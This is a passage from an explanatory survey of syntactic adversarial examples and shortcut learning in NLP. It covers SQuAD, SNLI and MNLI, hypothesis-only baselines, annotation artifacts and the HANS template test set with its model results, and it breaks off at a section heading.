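# Syntactic adversarial examples in language processing and the limits of held-out test accuracy

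## The tasks, the held-out test and the ways of altering it

A syntactic adversarial example is a text whose correct answer depends on sentence structure, and which a researcher has altered or written so that a language model will probably get it wrong but a human reader will not. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply that the actor paid the judge. A model that relies on shared words will predict that it does, because the first sentence contains every word of "The actor paid the judge." The same model may have an excellent test score, because in most test material a sentence that repeats another's words does follow from it.

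That pair comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, in which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set, HANS, around such cases. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) had misled question-answering models by adding a distracting sentence to the passage. Both groups started with models that did well on the usual kind of test, so it helps to know what that test can establish.

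### The held-out test

Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning relies on "one simple trick", which is to split the data into training and test sets. Researchers divide a dataset at random, fit a model to the larger part and score the model on the rest, the held-out test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a field in which the case for a new algorithm largely depends on its score beating the best earlier result on a benchmark.

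Developers hold examples back for testing because fitting selects a model that does well on the training examples, so its error on those examples underestimates its error elsewhere. According to Raschka's *Model Evaluation 2*, error on the test set has no such bias, provided that the test sample and the model are chosen independently. *Estimating the risk with a test sample* likens this independence to a warranty. The choices are no longer independent if a developer tunes the model's settings by watching the test score.

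If the test examples are also independent draws from the distribution that will supply future examples, ordinary sampling theory applies. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 86.7% on 10,000 examples that comes to about 0.34 percentage points, so accuracy on further data from the same source very probably lies between 86 and 87.4%. This is a strong result, and it explains why people trust held-out scores. (It is slightly too strong for many language datasets, where several examples share a passage or a sentence and so are not quite independent.)

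All of this applies only to in-distribution data, meaning data from the same probability distribution as the training set. There is no guarantee for other data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy example with pictures of stars and moons, where an object's position correlates with its category. A network can sort the pictures by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. The held-out pictures have the same regularities, so all three rules classify them correctly, and no amount of further data from that source would show which rule the network uses. The network in the example learned to use position. Testing on pictures with randomised sizes would reveal whether a network was counting pixels.

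Even a learner with a good average-case guarantee on its training distribution can fail on other inputs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) considers a learner that gets this guarantee by picking the shortest rule consistent with its training data. Suppose the task is to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s, and the training data contain only two such strings. Listing the two can be shorter than stating the general rule, so the learner may pick the list and fail on every longer string.

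### Reading comprehension: SQuAD

In reading comprehension, a model receives a passage and a question and has to answer from the passage. The standard dataset of the late 2010s was SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid crowdworkers wrote the questions and highlighted the answers, so each answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage. For example, one passage explains that precipitation is water vapour that has condensed and "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

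Rajpurkar and colleagues divided the articles at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development (checks made while building a model) and 10% for testing, so no test question concerns an article from the training set. But all the questions are about articles from the same encyclopedia, and crowdworkers wrote them under the same instructions, so any habit those workers had will appear in both the training and test questions.

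Two people can highlight slightly different spans and both be right, so SQuAD gives partial credit through a word-overlap score called F1. Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and a model returns "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores punctuation and the words *a*, *an* and *the*, which leaves four words in the prediction and two in the reference, with two in common. Precision, the share of predicted words that are in the reference, is 2/4. Recall, the share of reference words that the model found, is 2/2. F1 is their harmonic mean:

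$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

Under the stricter exact-match measure, the same answer scores zero. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 against any of them counts, and the dataset score is the average over questions. Because F1 gives partial credit, an average of 75% does not necessarily mean that three in four questions were answered correctly. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the others', people reached 86.8% F1 but only 77.0% exact match, mostly because they disagreed over inessential words.

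### Natural language inference: SNLI and MNLI

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, created the first very large dataset for it, SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs. They showed crowdworkers a photo caption, without the photo, and asked for three new captions. For "Two dogs are running through a field" their instructions gave these models:

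- Entailment (definitely true of the photo): "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral (might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction (definitely false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The labels reflect what a sensible person would conclude, which is a looser standard than logic. They also depend on whether the two sentences are taken to describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues settled such cases by tying each pair to a single photo. Four more workers relabelled each test pair, and the gold label is the one that at least three of the five people chose. For about 2% of pairs, no label got three votes. The test set has 10,000 pairs, and no photo caption appears in both the training and test data.

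Captions use a narrow range of English and contain few references to time, belief or obligation. To address this, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MNLI (also called MultiNLI) in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. The training data and the "matched" test examples come from five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test examples come from the other five, so MNLI includes a modest test of transfer to new genres.

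Their results show how hard it is to guess whether a score will carry over. After training on MNLI, ESIM, a neural network then among the best on SNLI, scored 72.3% on matched examples and 72.1% on mismatched ones, so five unfamiliar genres barely lowered its accuracy. On SNLI's captions, the same MNLI-trained network scored 60.7%, compared with 86.7% for ESIM trained on SNLI. Each figure is a sound estimate of accuracy on its own source, but no one could have predicted the 60.7% from the 72.3%.

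Testing on a second dataset is sometimes a poor way to detect shortcuts, meaning rules that give the right answer on most training examples without being the skill under test. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared question-answering datasets that researchers had used for this purpose and found that they differ vastly in how well they reveal shortcuts. The datasets largely share the same shortcuts, so a model can pass the second test the same way it passed the first. This is a good reason to alter examples deliberately.

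### Parse trees, BERT and large language models

Altering syntax requires a way to write it down. A constituent is a group of words that behaves as a unit, and a constituency parse is a tree that shows how small constituents combine into larger ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, parse "I prefer a morning flight" as follows, here slightly simplified and with parentheses for the branches:

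`(S (NP I) (VP (Verb prefer) (NP (Det a) (Noun morning) (Noun flight))))`

The sentence (S) "I prefer a morning flight" consists of a noun phrase (NP), "I", and a verb phrase (VP), "prefer a morning flight". The verb phrase consists of a verb, "prefer", and another noun phrase, "a morning flight". "A morning flight" is a constituent but "prefer a" is not, although both are runs of neighbouring words. This difference affects meaning. In "The doctor near the actor danced", the words "the actor danced" are adjacent, but the subject of "danced" is the whole phrase "the doctor near the actor", so it was the doctor who danced.

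Two kinds of model recur in the experiments. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced a network that learns from unlabelled text by predicting randomly hidden words from the context on both sides. They then added one small output layer and fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on labelled examples of a particular task.

A large language model typically learns to predict the next word from the words before it, on far more text than the 3.3 billion words BERT was trained on. Users generally give it a task as written instructions, so it can attempt NLI without fine-tuning on NLI data.

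BERT reached 86.7% on MNLI and an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, above the human F1 of 91.2 that Jia and Liang cite. SNLI and MNLI have stayed in use since then, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) used their development sets to evaluate large language models. It is harder to be sure that a test set is held out from these models, because a public test set may be in their training text.

### Standard and adversarial accuracy

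Jia and Liang set the ordinary test and the altered one side by side as two averages. Let $f$ be the model, $D$ the test set, and $(p, q, a)$ an example made of a paragraph, a question and the correct answer. Let $v$ be the score that the model gets on one example, which for SQuAD is F1. Standard accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big((p,q,a), f\big)$$

An adversary $A$ is any procedure that takes an example and returns a changed one, $(p', q', a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the same average after the change:

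$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f), f\big)$$

If a model scores 1, 1 and 0.67 on three questions, its standard accuracy is 0.89. If an alteration changes the second answer to a wrong one that shares no words with the reference, that score drops to 0 and the adversarial accuracy is 0.56. The same formulas apply to NLI, with the premise and hypothesis replacing the paragraph and question, and a score of 1 for a right label or 0 for a wrong one.

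Because $A$ takes the model $f$ as an input, an adversary may consult the model, try several changes and keep the most damaging one. It will then produce a lower accuracy than an adversary that picks a change without consulting the model. Adversarial accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the adversary, and two such figures are comparable only if the adversary worked the same way in both.

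Jia and Liang impose two conditions on an altered example. First, a human must accept $a'$ as the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$; otherwise the model would be marked wrong for the adversary's mistakes. Second, the altered example must be close to the original, because an adversary that could substitute any hard question would show only that the model fails on hard questions. They can check the first condition by asking people. They define the second only loosely ("somehow 'close'"), and there is no obvious way to measure closeness between texts.

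These formulas do not apply to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues did not alter existing test examples. They generated new ones from sentence templates, which are patterns with slots for words, and reported plain accuracy on each part of the set. HANS is a diagnostic set, which means that a model using a stated shortcut must fail on a known part of it. An adversarial set consists of altered examples that a model, but not a human, is likely to get wrong. "Challenge set" is the general term for any test set built to differ from the training distribution, including both of these types.

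### Overstability and oversensitivity

Researchers in language processing took the idea of an adversarial example from computer vision, where an adversary alters a picture with noise too faint for anyone to see, and the model changes its answer. Jia and Liang call this weakness oversensitivity, meaning that the model's answer changes even though the edit preserves the meaning.

The nearest thing text has to invisible noise is a paraphrase, but reliable paraphrases are hard to generate automatically because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Jia and Liang made use of this fact. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differ in two words and report different events. A model that treats them as equivalent suffers from overstability, which means giving the same answer even though an edit has changed the meaning.

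Jia and Liang classify a model's failure as overstability when an added distracting sentence misleads it, even though the changed answer looks like oversensitivity. They do so because they consider the added sentence rather than the whole passage. That sentence resembles one that would answer the question, but altered words keep it from doing so, and the model treats it as an answer anyway.

Researchers have four main ways to build altered examples, and each exposes a different mistake.

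| Method | Held fixed | What changes | Error it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence templates | The sentence pattern within each template | The words in the slots; between templates, the structure and often the correct label | Use of a shortcut named in advance, such as answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise's words (overstability) |
| Added text | The original passage, the question and the correct answer | An extra sentence that resembles the question without answering it | Overstability: the model takes the extra sentence for an answer |
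| Rewording | The meaning and the correct answer | Word choice or syntax: "The actor paid the judge" becomes "The judge was paid by the actor" | Oversensitivity: the model changes its answer |
| Meaning-changing edits | Most of the wording, or the syntax | The meaning, and with it the correct answer: "The actor paid the judge" becomes "The judge paid the actor" | Overstability: the model keeps its old answer |

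## How a model can score well without the skill being tested

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, averaged over the training examples. Learning a shortcut that works on most of those examples achieves most of the possible reduction. Learning the actual skill would reduce the loss further, but only through the few examples where the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues argue that training therefore does little to move a network beyond the shortcut. The held-out test set comes from the same source, so these exceptions are just as rare there, and a network that uses the shortcut scores almost as well as one that has the skill.

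How close the two scores are depends on how scarce the exceptions are. Call an example rare if the shortcut gives the wrong label for it, and common otherwise. If rare examples make up a share $r$ of the test set, accuracy is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = (1-r)\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{common}} + r\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rare}}$$

A network that always follows the shortcut gets every rare example wrong, so the second term is zero. Its accuracy is exactly $r$ lower than that of a network that does equally well on common examples and gets every rare one right.

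### The exceptions in MNLI

The lexical overlap heuristic is to answer "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so it is right in about 89% of the cases where it applies. The contradicting examples are a fraction $r = 261/392{,}702$ of the whole training set, so a network that fails all of them loses less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy.

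A test set of 10,000 examples with the same proportions would contain about seven exceptions. A network that followed the heuristic would lose about 0.07 points by getting all seven wrong, about a fifth of the standard error of an 86.7% score on a set that size (0.34 points). But if half of the test examples were exceptions, as in HANS, the same network could not score above 50%.

The same paper gives counts for two narrower heuristics:

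| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples | Right when it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | a complete constituent of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

Each row's counts include those of the rows below it. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves the pairs in which the hypothesis uses the premise's words but not as one unbroken run. The overlap heuristic is right for 884 of these pairs and wrong for 189, an accuracy of only 82%. One of the exceptions has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

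Even the 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the heuristic than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it finds that pattern. Neither shortcut requires any grasp of who did what to whom. The remaining 128 exceptions make up about 0.03% of the training set.

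One objection to this arithmetic is that the overlap heuristic applies to only 2,419 examples, or 0.6% of MNLI, so a network would gain little from adopting it. The gain may be larger if partial overlap also tends to go with entailment, but these counts don't cover partial overlap. The counts also don't rule out that a network learns the skill anyway or memorises the exceptions. They give a reason to suspect that networks use the heuristic, but testing this required HANS, where BERT and three other networks failed most of the cases that contradict the heuristic.

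A more recent experiment built the shortcut into the data on purpose. A fact-verification model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information. For *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built several versions of a dataset of scientific claims, changing only the evidence supplied with the "not enough information" examples. In one version, this evidence was just a placeholder. After they fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on that version, its F1 for the "not enough information" label was perfect on test examples with the same placeholder and zero on test examples whose evidence was on topic but inconclusive.

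Qiu and colleagues chose placeholders as an extreme case, since nobody would build a real dataset out of them. Their less blatant version used passages on unrelated topics, and the network trained on it nearly solved the matching test. But it recognised only 22% of the 54 on-topic examples that human annotators had confirmed as inconclusive. Training with on-topic evidence raised this to about 69%.

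### Hypothesis-only classifiers

Counting exceptions works only for a shortcut that someone has already thought of. Hiding part of the input is a broader check. An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only the hypothesis cannot do the task as intended. If it still beats the majority-class rate (the accuracy from always giving the most common label), the hypotheses must contain clues to their labels. Clues that come from the way people wrote the dataset are called annotation artifacts.

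Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the audit into four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

The best-known partial-input baseline for NLI comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They used only the hypotheses to train fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences.

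| Test set | Majority-class rate | Hypothesis only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

A classifier that ignores most word order and is never given a premise still labels two thirds of SNLI and over half of MNLI correctly. Gururangan and colleagues got similar results with two other kinds of classifier.

To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

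$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" measured how strongly each word in the hypotheses of SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions, was associated with each label. Its measure, pointwise mutual information, is zero when a word and a label occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often. The paper added 100 to each count to keep rare words from topping the list. Entailed hypotheses favoured general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral ones had added detail, such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" or a clause with "because". Contradictions had "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and also "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity a photo might show. "Cat" also signalled contradiction, probably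 because so many of the photos were of dogs.

Some of these habits may come from SNLI's instructions, whose example captions mentioned animals "outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers often produced an entailment by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis that uses only premise words is entailed about 96% of the time, so the overlap heuristic is even more reliable in SNLI than in MNLI.

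Artifacts can carry over from one dataset to another. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a network on SNLI's hypotheses alone and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of a label above a random example without that label. Chance is 0.5. The network scored 0.85 on SNLI, about 0.63 on MNLI and 0.63 on SICK, a dataset whose sentence pairs were generated automatically rather than written by crowdworkers to fit a label. It was close to chance on a fourth dataset, JOCI. A network trained on MNLI's hypotheses scored 0.46 on JOCI, so MNLI's clues were slightly misleading there. The artifacts a model has learned may therefore help or hurt its score on another dataset.

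### Text written by language models, and newer benchmarks

Replacing the crowdworkers with language models did not remove the artifacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone, and it reached 72% accuracy on the human-written data, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

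The models' hypotheses had patterns similar to the crowdworkers' but were more repetitive. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human-written ones. Many of the words that gave away the label were in the prompt, including "couch", which comes from the example contradiction in SNLI's instructions. Proebsting and Poliak used unfiltered output from 2023 models, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models or carefully curated data.

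Audits of current benchmarks still find strong clues. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, and its latest version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 62.5% without the negation count. As Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, a negative answer is often the natural reply to a question about a misconception, so the negation clue comes partly from the subject matter.

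The same six features were also tested on 13 other benchmarks. The AUC was 0.64 on MNLI, 0.59 on SNLI and close to chance on two question-answering sets, BoolQ and PIQA. It was 0.97 on HaluEval QA, which contrasts accurate answers with hallucinated ones. The false answers in that set average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, so a classifier can do very well by picking the shorter answer.

### A weak partial-input score does not prove that a dataset is clean

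A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect the lexical overlap heuristic, because overlap is a relation between the hypothesis and a premise it never sees. Feng and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show how bad this blind spot can be. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the two together determined the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
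| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains all three labels, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A premise-only audit and a hypothesis-only audit would both miss the pattern, but a model given both sentences could memorise the nine combinations and label every example correctly.

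Feng and colleagues also found a real case in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised this to 74.6%, a net gain of 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". No person could infer a contradiction from that, but SNLI contains many captions about children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses in which a child cries. The word "camera" may be weak evidence of a smile, and so not a pure artifact, but the classifier is still guessing at the premise from one word rather than reading it.

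*SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two language models scored between 21 and 29% F1 on its hypotheses alone, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. The low scores suggest that the hypotheses alone contain few clues those models could exploit, but they don't test for clues that involve both sentences. A model can also score below chance because it defaults to one label when it has no premise. If it always answered "neutral" in that case, its F1 would be about 17% when averaged over three equally common labels, whatever clues the hypotheses contained.

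### A strong partial-input score does not prove that a full model uses the clue

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, compares its metadata-only classifiers to hypothesis-only baselines and treats their success as a reason to scrutinise the benchmark, not the model under evaluation. This is correct because that model is different from the partial-input classifier and has information the classifier lacked.

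Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, which is given both premise and hypothesis, scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy examples and 71.3% on the hard ones. From this gap, Gururangan and colleagues inferred that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that reading, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. A model that only copied the hypothesis-only classifier's answers would score zero on the hard examples, so ESIM's 71.3% shows that it was also using something else.

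Editing the premise tests more directly whether a model uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) picked SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only or bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, then rewrote each premise to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks the ox in a green field, contradicts the hypothesis, while the new premise, in which she rides it across the Sahara, entails it. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would keep its original answer, which would now be wrong.

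RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, was trained on full pairs and scored 91% on the ordinary test. It averaged about 73% on the 300 edited SNLI examples, so it was certainly reading the premises, but its accuracy was only 42% when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score is a warning that a full model might be ignoring the context, not proof that it is. The claim in their title that models don't ignore context ("but they don't") is stronger than this evidence supports.

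Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets. They took sentence pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with one from a random other example. The two sentences were then unrelated, so the model should have changed its answer to "neutral". How often models failed to do so depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3, which learned the tasks from demonstrations in its prompt, failed more often as demonstrations were added, even though its test accuracy improved.

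A model may use a clue in a benchmark only after training on that benchmark's labels. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's attempt at a task and names the step where the agent went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's developers had created each error by inserting an instruction at one step. As a side effect, the last step with any written reasoning was the faulty one in all but one log, so always choosing that step was 99.7% accurate. GPT-4.1, with no training on the benchmark, scored 58.8%, while small models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%.

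Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the faulty step and left the error in place. The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which was trained on the benchmark, lost 4 and 9. A simple classifier that processed each step separately, and so could not detect where the reasoning stopped, also lost 9 points, which suggests that the extra text accounts for only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' losses.

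## Testing a suspected shortcut with sentence templates

A researcher who suspects that a model uses a shortcut based on comparing the two sentences, such as lexical overlap, can write sentence pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong label and check whether the model gets them wrong. McCoy and colleagues did this with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They defined each shortcut exactly, wrote templates for which it gives the right label and others for which it gives the wrong one, filled the slots from a restricted vocabulary, and scored each sentence type separately.

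### The three shortcuts

HANS targets the three shortcuts for which McCoy and colleagues had counted counterexamples in MNLI. A model that follows these shortcuts predicts "entailment" when the hypothesis consists of words from the premise (lexical overlap), an unbroken run of those words (subsequence) or a complete constituent of the premise (constituent).

| Shortcut | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
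| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| Subsequence | "The artist and the student called the judge." → "The student called the judge." | "The judges heard the actors resigned." → "The judges heard the actors." |
| Constituent | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." → "The judges shouted." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

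Each shortcut fails here for a different reason. "The lawyer visited the doctors" reverses who visited whom. In the second row, the judges heard that the actors had resigned, but may never have heard the actors themselves. In the third, "if" leaves open whether the actor slept.

Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it in the table. A constituent of the premise is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run always consists of words from the premise. A model that follows the overlap shortcut will therefore answer "entailment" in all three rows, while following only the constituent shortcut would not by itself cause errors in the first two. To make this difference visible in the scores, McCoy and colleagues excluded unbroken runs of the premise from the hypotheses in the overlap set, and constituents from those in the subsequence set.

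### Writing and filling the templates

One of the templates for the subsequence shortcut is

`The N1 P the N2 V. → The N2 V.`

where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. One way of filling the slots gives "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The correct label is non-entailment, because it was the lawyer who ran. Every other filling has the same label, so nobody has to label the pairs one by one.

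For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that support it and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 examples from each. This gives 10,000 examples per shortcut and 30,000 altogether. Half of them contradict a shortcut, whereas such examples are rare in MNLI.

Filling template slots at random produces some nonsensical sentences, and a model can use the nonsense to guess the label. "The student read the book" does not entail "The book read the student", but a model could label this pair correctly just because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues avoided this by using a core vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject of every verb, or a plausible object of every transitive verb. As a result, almost all the nouns in HANS are occupations, such as doctor, judge and actor. Some templates needed extra words, which the researchers checked by hand.

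They also controlled for what the training data could have taught a model about each verb. In "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer", the verb "believed" takes a clause as its object. A network that had only encountered "I believed the man" might misread the sentence because it had never met that use of the verb. A pattern of phrases that a verb can combine with, such as a following noun phrase or clause, is called a frame. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in every frame that the template depends on.

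### A template built from scratch

A matched pair of templates could test the suspicion that a model ignores the structure of relative clauses and relies on shared words instead.

1. **State the shortcut.** Here it is lexical overlap.
2. **Write a template on which the shortcut is right.** `The N1 that V1 the N2 V2. → The N1 V1 the N2.` For example, "The doctor that thanked the judge slept" entails "The doctor thanked the judge."
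3. **Write a template on which it is wrong, changing as little as possible.** `The N1 that the N2 V1 V2. → The N1 V1 the N2.` "The doctor that the judge thanked slept" does not entail "The doctor thanked the judge", because the judge did the thanking.
4. **Rule out the narrower shortcuts.** The hypothesis is not an unbroken run of either premise, so neither the subsequence nor the constituent shortcut applies.
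5. **Choose the words.** With ten nouns, eight transitive verbs and five intransitive ones, each template has 10 × 9 × 8 × 5 = 3,600 possible fillings, as long as the two nouns differ. The label must be correct for all of them. "Met" would break the second template, because if the judge met the doctor, then the doctor met the judge. "Thanked", "helped" and "advised" are safe.
6. **Generate and score.** After checking that the verbs are common enough in the training data, draw 1,000 fillings, use them in both templates and report the two accuracies separately.

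The two premises contain the same seven words, and the two hypotheses are identical. A classifier that ignores word order or reads only the hypothesis must give both pairs the same answer, so it gets exactly one of every two pairs right. To score above 50%, a model must use the premise's word order.

*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) applies a similar control in a templated test set inspired by HANS. Its entailed and non-entailed pairs have identical word overlap, so a baseline that measures overlap cannot tell them apart. The templates also put a noun directly before a verb that has a different subject, which can lead a model to mistake that noun for the subject.

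### Scoring by label

Models trained on MNLI choose between three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), but HANS has only two, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction because it was often unclear which applied. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, which suggests "neutral". But a reader would probably infer that the actor did not, which could count as a contradiction by the loose standard of NLI. They took the model's most probable label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

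Another way to reduce the three labels to two is to add the neutral and contradiction probabilities, rather than take the single most probable label. If a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, the most probable label is entailment, but adding the other two gives non-entailment 0.60. In practice this made little difference, because the models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label, and then the two rules must agree. Merging neutral and contradiction before training also gave similar results.

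Half of the examples in HANS are labelled "entailment" and half "non-entailment", so overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two halves. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%. A model that always answers "non-entailment" also scores 50%, and one that guesses at random scores close to that. Since all three get about the same overall score despite behaving very differently, results on HANS need to be split by label.

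### How the first four models did

McCoy and colleagues tested four networks trained on MNLI. They picked three because each processes a sentence in a way that might favour one of the shortcuts. Decomposable Attention (DA) aligns the words of the two sentences without any information about word order, which suits the overlap shortcut. ESIM reads a sentence in order, so it might favour subsequences. SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree supplied with the sentence, so it might favour constituents. The fourth network, BERT, was the strongest model on MNLI at the time.

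| Model | MNLI test | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

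All four models were nearly perfect where the shortcuts give the right label, but most scores were below 10% where the shortcuts give the wrong one, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Averaged over both labels, BERT scored about 55% and the others 50 or 51%, which alone would look like guessing.

The guesses about which network would favour which shortcut were not very accurate. ESIM apparently didn't use word order, although, unlike DA, it could have. SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the non-entailed constituent cases, even though it works with constituents. As McCoy and colleagues point out, all three networks had the same training data, so MNLI must contain some signal against the shortcuts, and SPINN's use of parse trees helped it pick up that signal.

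### Reading the subcases

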